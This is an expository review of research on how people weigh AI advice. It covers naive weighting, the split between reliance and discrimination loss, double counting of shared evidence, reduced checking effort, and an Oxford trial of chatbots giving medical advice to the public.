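If both squared errors are 100, the best weight is 0.5, which reduces the error to 50. A weight of 0.3 reduces it to 58, so she gets most of the benefit. But suppose the adviser is an AI whose typical error is half hers, which makes its squared error 25. The best weight is now 0.8, for an error of 20. A weight of 0.3 gives 51, about twice the 25 she would get by copying the AI. Even equal weights give 31, which is worse than copying. For this reason *Context of advice*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, treats equal weighting as a form of discounting when the adviser is an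 expert.

Most people seem to discount advice in general, and the evidence is mostly against the idea that they discount AI advice because they distrust machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Liu and Sinchaisri found no clear difference in either direction. Their pooled estimates of the weight of advice were 0.65 for a city's own AI system, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert, with wide margins of error. When they averaged each participant's weights instead, the order reversed, with 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44.

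Agarwal and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that professional radiologists also gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and that they counted shared evidence twice.

In one set of rounds in the forecasting game, participants saw two AI recommendations, and their final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average. The average of the two recommendations would have been off by 25.0. Each participant played only one such round, so the figures are rough, but people would have done better here by leaving out their own first forecast. In earlier rounds with two AI sources, they had given that forecast about a third of the weight.

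*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that being too trusting can end very badly outside the laboratory. On that view, their caution is a sensible habit that happens to lower their earnings in the experiments. The argument is stronger for a stranger's tip than for software with a long public record of accuracy, though most participants in AI experiments have never seen such a record.

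### The same weight in every case

Giving the AI's advice the right weight on average would not solve the problem, because the right weight changes from case to case. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, while a shop manager forecasts 120 for the first and 130 for the second. Nothing unusual is happening with the first product, and it sells 100. For the second, the manager knows that the only other shop nearby has just closed, information the algorithm lacks, and the product sells 140.

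If she always uses her own forecast, her errors on the two products are 20 and 10, an average of 15. If she always averages her forecast with the algorithm's, they are 10 and 25, an average of 17.5. If she always uses the algorithm's forecast, they are 0 and 40, an average of 20. No fixed weighting of the two forecasts gets her average error below 15, but using the algorithm's forecast for the first product and her own for the second reduces it to 5.

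In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people adjust how closely they follow an algorithm when they know something it doesn't. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they knew anything useful. The researchers call this naive advice weighting. It made people follow the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

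Telling these participants to trust the algorithm more would have helped with some products and hurt with others. The researchers had more success with two other approaches. In a second experiment, they showed people which features the algorithm used, which cut prediction error by 25%. Someone who can see that the algorithm has no data on local competitors can tell when her own knowledge is worth adding. In a third experiment, they encouraged people to use their private information only to adjust the algorithm's number, instead of averaging that number with their own forecast. This cut error by 34%. The shop manager would then start from 100 and add only the extra sales she expected from the closure.

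### Separating how often from which cases

In many decisions, a person who disagrees with her AI must choose one of the two answers because they can't be averaged, as when she judges whether a video is fake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss for such decisions.

The reliance level is how often the person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from their own first answer. Cases where the two answers agree don't count, because there is nothing to choose between.

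Suppose a person and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 videos is real or fake, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The person is then right on the other 40. If she follows the AI on 60 videos picked at random, she can expect to get 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 right. If she always follows it, which she could do without watching the videos, she gets 60 right. Following the AI only as often as it is right therefore gives her a lower expected score than always following it.

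Guo and colleagues call the score of 60 the rational baseline, the best score possible from always following the AI or always following the person. The rational benchmark is the best score possible for an ideal decision-maker who sees each case along with both answers and picks one of the answers each time. Suppose 50 of the 100 videos are sharp and 50 are blurry, and the AI is right on 45 of the sharp ones but only 15 of the blurry ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp videos and the person on blurry ones, and gets 45 sharp videos and 35 blurry ones right, for a score of 80. It follows the AI on half the videos, so the appropriate reliance level here is 50%.

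Earlier researchers usually defined appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that standard, even the ideal decision-maker fails 20 times, because it accepts five wrong answers on sharp videos and rejects 15 right ones on blurry videos, although nobody could have done better with the same information. Guo and colleagues also point out that this definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. A team that does worse than its AI seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet most of its mistakes may have come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much reliance.

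Their solution is to ask how well the person could have done without changing her reliance level. If she had to follow the AI on 60 of the 100 videos, the best choice would be all 50 sharp ones and ten of the blurry ones. She would be right about 45 sharp videos, about 3 of the 10 blurry ones where she followed the AI, and about 28 of the 40 where she kept her own answer, a total of 76. Her shortfall from the benchmark then has two parts:

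80 − 52 = (80 − 76) + (76 − 52)

The first part, 4 videos, is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The second part, 24 videos, is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. The gap here is 20 videos, so the results are 0.2 and 1.2. The table shows the losses in videos.

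| What the person does in the 100 disagreements | Right answers | Best score at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on a random 60 | 52 | 76 | 4 | 24 |
| Follows the AI on a random 50 | 50 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows the AI on sharp videos only | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the ideal reliance level but the worst score. The first person follows the AI 60% of the time, which is above the appropriate level. Persuading her to follow it less often would remove her reliance loss but leave her with two more mistakes.

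The third row shows why the split shouldn't be read too literally. A person who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, but only because she never tries to tell good advice from bad. She is no better at it than the others. The first person would gain 8 right answers by copying the AI, twice her reliance loss. The two losses describe a person's mistakes at her current level of reliance, but they don't predict how much she would gain from a particular change. Guo and colleagues accept that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

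### Three experiments with a second look

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments, and in each case it changed or sharpened what the original researchers had concluded.

In the first experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with varying amounts of AI help. People did better, and accepted the AI's answers more often, when they saw more of its information. The reanalysis shows that, with every kind of help, they would have done better by copying the AI. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from having the human answers in addition to the AI's. The AI was so much better than the participants that the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance, and Guo and colleagues call it poorly suited to studying the subject.

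People who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, but a smaller discrimination loss. This difference is harder to explain, because a single accuracy figure is the same for every review, so people can't use it alone to tell which predictions to doubt. Perhaps they compared the figure with how sure they felt about each review, and deferred to the AI mainly when they felt unsure.

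The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part with multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not measurably improve the teams' performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

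The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss, and the teams had covered only a small part of the distance between the baseline and the benchmark. Over-reliance does little harm when a person follows the AI slightly too often but picks her cases well. The extra cases are then those where she and the AI are about equally likely to be right, so it matters little which answer she chooses. Choosing badly among the remaining cases lowers performance far more.

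The discrimination loss may be overestimated, for the same reason as the maximum payoff in the deepfake reanalysis. An ideal decision-maker who knows the recorded data completely practically knows the correct answers, so the benchmark is an upper limit, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower limit, and discrimination loss was again the main loss in the LSAT data. The ranking of the two losses is therefore better supported than the size of the gap between them.

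In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the AI's. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but those who answered first did relatively better when measured against the baseline and the benchmark. In the main analysis, they had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so answering first improved how often they followed the AI but not their choice of which cases to follow it on. This result is the least secure of the three because the appendix with the grouped data reports the opposite difference in reliance loss, though that may just be a wording error.

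The method covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't fit estimates such as a house price or a sales forecast, where people usually settle on a number between the two. It also can't distinguish someone who misjudges the AI from someone who misjudges herself. A doctor may follow bad advice because she overrates the software on blurry scans or because she underrates her own ability to read them. Guo and colleagues leave separating these causes to later work.

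### The cost of believing a wrong AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows that an AI's mistakes are a significant worry, in addition to discounting and poor choice of cases. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online, an AI sorted patients in a way unrelated to the truth.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient in turn, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled as having low sensitivity. If they had given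 it to 89% of both groups, each physician would have seen about five more recoveries among the 30 patients in the low-sensitivity group.

Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both highly sensitive patients and the rest, but the physicians rated it 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was made a detectable difference to how often they gave the drug.

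In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero in both cases.

The AI's labels explain only part of this. Everyone in both experiments worked with the labels, so only the differences between the two groups of patients can be attributed to them. In the second experiment, physicians greatly overrated the drug even for patients the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit. Vinas and colleagues note that people readily come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. For the highly sensitive patients, the ratings in both experiments were close to 70, the percentage who recovered after treatment,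 as if physicians had largely ignored what happened to untreated patients.

Physicians also had less evidence against the labels than it seems. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more between the two recovery rates for about a third of physicians. Nobody told the physicians that the AI was unsound, and those who started out believing it was probably sound had no strong reason to change their minds. The experiment convincingly shows that doctors can work with a worthless classifier for 60 patients without noticing, but it is weaker evidence that they reasoned badly about it.

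The physicians also had only the label to go on, with no symptoms, history or test results. For this reason, Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real clinics. Doctors can be harder to mislead when they have knowledge of their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who knew some medicine but had little experience, deferred more to the wrong advice. Doctors may resist bad AI advice by checking it against something else they know, which would explain both results.

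### Why neither more trust nor less is the answer

It would have been excellent advice to tell the physicians in the two experiments to trust the AI less, and to tell people using the AI that judged hotel reviews to trust it more, since copying that AI beat everything people did with it. General advice about trust works in these extreme cases because one source has almost nothing to add to the other, so a single policy is right for nearly every decision.

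Between the extremes it achieves much less. If the person with the 100 disagreements follows the AI at random, her number of right answers is 40 plus 20 times her reliance level, so changing how much she trusts the AI can only move her between 40 and 60. To get the other 20 right answers, she has to notice that the AI is good on sharp videos and bad on blurry ones. Neither a warning that the AI makes mistakes nor a statement that it is right in 60% of their disagreements helps her notice this. Such messages can even do harm. If a warning makes her reject more advice on all videos, she will lose good answers on the sharp ones along with bad answers on the blurry ones.

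A team's measured trust in the AI can therefore look appropriate even when the team loses a lot of information. A hospital that surveys its doctors, or counts how often they accept the software's suggestions, learns at most their reliance level. To measure the discrimination loss, it needs each doctor's initial answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer, for enough cases to see where the doctor and the AI each tend to be right. Few hospitals record the doctor's initial answer, because doctors usually see the AI's output before they settle on one.

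## Shared evidence, double counting and reduced effort

A doctor's answer before she sees the AI's output also shows how much she already knows, and that knowledge limits how much the AI can help her. Software that reads X-rays as well as a specialist may help a junior doctor a lot but add almost nothing for a specialist who notices the same things in the same image.

### What an AI adds to one person's knowledge

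In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call this the marginal value of the AI's information. They write it v(A|H), where A is the AI's signal and H is everything the person knows. It is the value of the two together minus the value of the person's information alone:

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Both terms on the right assume the best possible use of the information. Complementary information value is a similar measure, but it uses the person's recorded decisions as its baseline rather than everything she knows.

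The marginal value can be far smaller or far larger than the AI's value on its own, v(A). Amin and colleagues show how it can be larger with the example of a rare disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and each raise a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. They use different evidence, so their errors are unrelated. Among a million people, the doctor flags 700 of the 1,000 who are ill and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are not, so her flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease. The same is true of the AI's flag. But both flag 490 of the ill and only about 100 of the healthy, so two flags mean an 83.1% chance.

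Suppose treatment makes sense only when the chance of disease is above 50%. Neither the doctor nor the AI would treat anyone when working alone, so each signal has no value by itself, like each coin in the earlier coin-toss example. The two signals together justify treating 590 people, of whom 490 are ill.

Now suppose the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and flags patients for exactly the same reasons. Two flags then imply the same 6.5% chance of illness as one, so v(A|H) is zero. If the doctor believes the AI has independently confirmed her suspicion, she will do worse than she would have without the AI, because she will put the chance at 83.1% and treat all 10,690 people she has flagged, only 700 of whom are ill.

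### Benefit minus misuse

Amin and colleagues prove a theorem that separates the two things at work in this example. It holds for squared error and a family of similar losses:

person's loss alone − her loss with the AI = v(A|H) − penalty for misuse

The penalty is the average distance between her answer and the answer an ideal decision-maker would give with the same information. When the loss is squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the AI makes her decisions worse.

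The earlier video example fits the equation. The AI's verdict could have added 0.067 to the person's payoff. She averaged the two probabilities, which left her answers an average squared distance of 0.017 from the ideal ones, so she gained only 0.050.

The theorem doesn't predict how large the penalty will be. Amin and colleagues note that the two terms can grow together, because people may misuse a more valuable AI more badly. The theorem also assumes that the person makes perfect use of her own information when she works alone, which few people do. An AI that corrects a doctor's overconfidence could therefore help her by more than v(A|H).

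### Counting the same evidence twice

To find the size of the penalty, Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI that both estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of cues. Each cue equals the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The person averages the cues she has, and the AI averages its own.

Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses three test results and the doctor has seen two of them, the overlap is 0.67, whatever else she has noticed about the patient.

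The person in the model knows exactly how accurate she is and how accurate the AI is. Her one mistake is correlation neglect: she treats the AI's estimate as independent of hers even though they share cues. She weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a source with three times as many cues has three times the precision. These would be the right weights if nothing overlapped. Her average squared error is

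1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_H is the precision of her own estimate, τ_A is the precision of the AI's, and τ_0 is the precision of the prior, meaning what anyone would know before looking at the case, such as the usual range of a blood test. The first term, 1/T, is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and it is also the error she thinks she has. The second term, which is zero when there is no overlap, arises because an error in a shared cue enters her answer twice, once through her own estimate and once through the AI's.

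In this example, the prior and the person's own estimate each have a precision of 1, and the overlap is 0.67. Working alone, the person has an average squared error of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the AI has one of 1/(1 + τ_A). The table gives the errors for three AIs of increasing precision, and its last column is for an ideal user who allows for the overlap.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double counts | Ideal user |
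|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weakest AI worsens the decisions of the person who double counts, the middle one gives her complementary performance, and the strongest does better without her. Complementary performance occurs only when the AI's precision is between 0.68 and about 1.10. Below that range she should not look at the AI, and above it the AI alone is best.

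The harmful range disappears when the person already has fewer than half of the AI's cues. Even a very weak AI then gives her more new evidence than repeated evidence, so she always does better with it than without it. The team does best until the AI is precise enough to do better alone, which happens at a precision of about 1.55 when the overlap is 0.45. When the overlap is above 0.75, the team is never best. The person should then decide alone while she is more precise than the AI, and the AI should decide alone once it becomes more precise than her.

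The limit of 0.75 is specific to this case. The general limit is ½ + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), which rises towards 1 as the person's evidence becomes stronger relative to the prior. For someone with a precision of 3, the limit is 0.875, so an expert can benefit from an AI that repeats most of what she knows, as long as the AI's precision is in the right range.

### Does the AI eventually win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI improves, it always reaches a point where it should decide alone. They state that this assumes people never get better at using AI. The result does not hold for the ideal user in the last column of the table, who never does worse than the AI.

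Real users may change how they use an AI over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists at first rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Patient mortality didn't change. It is hard to tell whether the radiologists got better at using the AI, because the study measures how often they agreed with it, and agreement would rise whether they had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it.

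The conclusion also has a problem within the model, because overlap cannot stay at 0.67 while the AI's precision grows without limit. The shared cues can't outnumber the person's cues, so if her precision is 1, the AI's can reach at most 1/0.67, or about 1.49. Even that is possible only if the AI could in principle obtain everything she sees. Suppose 30% of her evidence comes from things no record contains, such as how the patient walked into the room. The AI's precision can then never exceed 0.7/0.67, or about 1.04, which is below the 1.10 at which it would overtake the team. With an overlap of 0.67, the AI can overtake the team only if it has access to more than about 74% of her evidence.

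Amin and colleagues hold overlap fixed on the grounds that an AI picking up new cues at random from the pool it has access to would collect familiar and unfamiliar ones in constant proportions. But AI systems seem more likely to learn the common, well-documented patterns first, which experts also know, and the obscure ones later. Overlap would then fall as the AI improved, and a person who double counts would do better than the model predicts. Amin and colleagues accept that overlap would also change if the AI gained new kinds of data or if people shifted their attention to other evidence. They suggest training AI on what people miss to reduce overlap, and leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work.

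The bell-curve cues are a more serious restriction. With them, the AI's marginal value to a person is always smaller than its value alone, so the rare-disease example, in which two signals that are worthless alone become valuable together, cannot occur. The three ranges therefore describe tasks where the person and the AI are partial substitutes, such as estimating a price from similar sales, and are a poor guide to tasks where each has half of the information the decision requires. The exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to any hospital, but it should remain true in other models that the less an AI adds to what its user knows, the less misuse it takes to make her worse off.

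### What radiologists did with an accurate AI

The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from the radiology experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), whose abstract reported both discounting and double counting. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The AI model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition.

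The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and notes from the doctor who ordered the scan, none of which the AI used. Most participants judged each patient only once. But 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and another 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The answers from these 68 radiologists show how the AI changed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

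Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results barely changed when they defined the correct answer in other ways or included only patients for whom the panel's opinion was clear.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means how often a radiologist or the AI gave a higher probability to a patient with the condition than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. An optimal combination of a radiologist's answer and the AI's would have scored 0.88, but most of the possible gain was available from the AI alone.

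Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but they gained nothing overall from combining it with the AI's probabilities.

The AI's average effect on radiologists was about zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists' assessments improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

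Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the ideal answer than where she began. To produce losses, she must sometimes move too far or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that allows for both mistakes. In terms of odds (the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it isn't), the version that fits best is

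odds with the AI = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the AI's output is if the patient has the condition than if not. For an ideal user both exponents would be 1, and the strength would count only what the AI adds to her own reading.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's output is four times as likely for patients who have it as for patients who don't. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 63%. According to the equation, she raises it to only about 40%, which is too low. But if the AI's output is based only on a shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 30%, and 40% is too high.

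She can also adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have the condition, and she sees an obvious shadow that would normally push the AI's probability to 70%. If the AI gives only 30%, that suggests it has detected something reassuring, so she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI as independent, she will raise it, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists did raise their estimates on average, while an ideal user would have lowered them.

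Agarwal and colleagues estimate that neglecting the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's would lead radiologists to revise their estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of judgments. In those judgments, the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, although an ideal user would have reduced it by 0.085. Equations in which radiologists allow for the overlap fitted the data much worse than those in which they neglect it. The researchers also considered whether fear of being sued makes radiologists revise their estimates only upwards, but the radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong.

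Underweighting the AI and double counting shared evidence partly offset each other. With an overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 0.3, a person who gave the AI only a quarter of the weight its precision warrants would have an average squared error of 0.492, compared with 0.511 if she gave it full weight and 0.5 if she worked alone. Radiologists who learned to give the AI more weight, without learning what evidence it shares with them, could therefore become less accurate.

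*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for data-generating process), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds that they give the AI too little weight. The evidence that radiologists neglect overlap is less direct, since nobody can observe which features of an X-ray a radiologist used. The estimate assumes that the probabilities she gave without the AI, across several conditions, capture everything in her reading that is related to the AI's output.

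The radiologists also differed considerably, and 48% of them improved with the AI. Their preparation was a set of instructions, a video and fifty example X-rays with the AI's output, which gave them little chance to learn how the AI's errors relate to their own. The experiment does not show whether months of practice with feedback would remove the bias.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should judge each case for airspace opacity, a common finding, given the AI's probability and assuming people behave like these radiologists. When a missed diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists used the AI perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

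### Looking less closely

So far the person's own evidence has been fixed, but a doctor who sees a risk score at the start of a consultation can still choose how many tests to order, and the score may affect that choice. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives AI advice, then gathers as much further information as she thinks is worth the effort before deciding. She knows how reliable the AI is and never counts the same evidence twice. They judge only the quality of her final decision, not the effort behind it, because a patient or an employer usually sees only the decision.

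They prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions. She gathers information until she is sure enough, and in their model a head start from the AI doesn't change how sure she needs to be.

With three possibilities, advice can do harm. In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 points from a treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and the other 60% are harmed and lose 3. Untreated patients score zero. Suppose the doctor loses one point for each nat of information she gathers (a nat is the unit of Shannon information when using natural logarithms). Without an AI, her best plan is to test just enough to treat 86% of the severe patients, 44% of the mild ones and about 1% of those the treatment would harm. Her patients then gain a total of about 364 points per 1,000 patients.

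Now she gets an AI that identifies every severe patient without error. She treats those 100 people and earns 300 points. Among the other 900, the treatment would harm two out of three, and the most she could gain from finding a mild patient is one point. Further testing is no longer worthwhile, so she stops and treats none of them. The quality of her decisions falls from 364 to 300, even though the AI is never wrong and she has made no mistake. From her own point of view she is much better off, because she no longer loses about 244 points to testing.

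Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. With four possibilities, they find a second kind of harm, attention dilution, in which advice draws a person's effort away from the distinctions that matter most. They also show that, wherever harm is possible, making the AI more informative can first lower decision quality and then raise it. These results are an exception to the claim by Amin and colleagues that a team can fail to beat both its members only because the person misuses the AI. The claim holds when the person's information is fixed, but here the advice reduces that information.

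Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* has a simpler model in which a better AI can do harm even when there are only two possibilities. A recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good enough can accept the AI's view or spend a fixed amount of effort to find out for certain. Suppose checking is worth the effort only when the risk of error is above 10%. If the AI leaves her 85% sure about a candidate, she checks and decides correctly. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she doesn't check and is wrong 5% of the time.

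The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about the effort of checking. Chen and colleagues assume that removing the last bit of doubt takes little effort when little doubt remains, while Dell'Acqua assumes that a check takes the same effort however sure the recruiter already is. Dell'Acqua's assumption seems closer to many jobs, since reading a CV or taking a second look at a scan takes about as long whether or not the person is already fairly sure, although no amount of reading makes a recruiter certain.

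He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's mathematical ability, the only thing the recruiters had to judge. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect one or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

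Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its recommendations more often. They were also less accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in the share of correct decisions was small enough to be due to chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the published regressions that recruiters made about 72.3% of decisions correctly with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. If they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, so these results don't fit very well with the idea that they stopped paying attention and deferred to it. To end up at 74%, they must have overruled correct recommendations on at least one application in ten, so they went on trusting their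 own judgment even though they looked less closely at the applications.

Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have changed how people worked, independently of the accuracy figures. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, which is reasonable because it only just reached statistical significance. He is more confident about the differences in time and effort.

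Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better results from a worse AI. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did better than novices with the 75% AI and worse than novices with the more accurate ones, apparently because they were more willing to depart from the AI's advice. But even with the weaker AI, the recruiters as a group were only about as accurate as the AI alone. On Collins's figures, a firm would gain about one percentage point by choosing the weaker AI to keep its recruiters alert, and about ten by having them always follow the better AI.

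## What is lost between a chatbot and its user

The recruiters and radiologists in those experiments saw the AI's verdict on every case without having to ask. Someone who consults a chatbot has to describe the case herself, so information can be lost on the way into the model as well as on the way out. If she leaves out the symptom that matters most, the model may give good advice for a milder illness than hers. If she describes everything, she still has to pick out the right answer from a reply that may mention several, and then believe it.

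### Four places to look for the loss

Suppose a woman has gallstones, which often cause bouts of severe pain in the upper right of the belly. A researcher with a full written description of her case can give it to the model and ask what is wrong. The answer shows whether the model can identify gallstones when it has all the details. He can then ask the same question using only the words she typed. If she wrote just that her stomach hurts, and the model no longer names gallstones, it failed because her message left out details it needed.

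He can also check whether the reply she received mentions gallstones. It may not, even if her message contained enough to identify them, perhaps because she asked only whether stress could be the cause and the reply dealt only with stress. Finally, he can ask her what she thinks is wrong and what she plans to do. If the reply named gallstones and she doesn't, the information was lost after the chatbot gave it to her.

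Many published figures come from only one of these places. A medical exam score measures the model's answers to full cases. A Penn State study found that chatbots answered general users' everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. Neither figure can show where information is lost, because that requires following the same cases from the full description to the user's conclusion.

### The Oxford trial

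In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tracked most of what happened between chatbot and user in ten medical cases. Three doctors wrote scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The University of Oxford's announcement (2026) gives the examples of a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath.

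Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two scenarios as if they had the symptoms themselves. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers.

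The table compares the answers the models gave when shown the full scenarios with the conversations and with people's final answers. The first two rows are averages over the three models, and the last row gives an upper limit that none of the three chatbot groups reached.

| Where the researchers measured | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
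| Anywhere in the conversation | about 69% | – |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, each with a margin of error of about six points. In about 26 of every hundred cases, the models could have named a relevant condition but didn't. In at least another 34, a relevant condition came up but the user left it out of their answer. More than half of the total loss therefore happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

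The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%. Web pages may have an advantage because a page about a condition lists its symptoms, so readers can compare the list with their own case and recognize symptoms they would not have thought to mention to a chatbot.

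### Choosing from the reply

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The radiologists and forecasters had similar difficulty working out which advice to follow.

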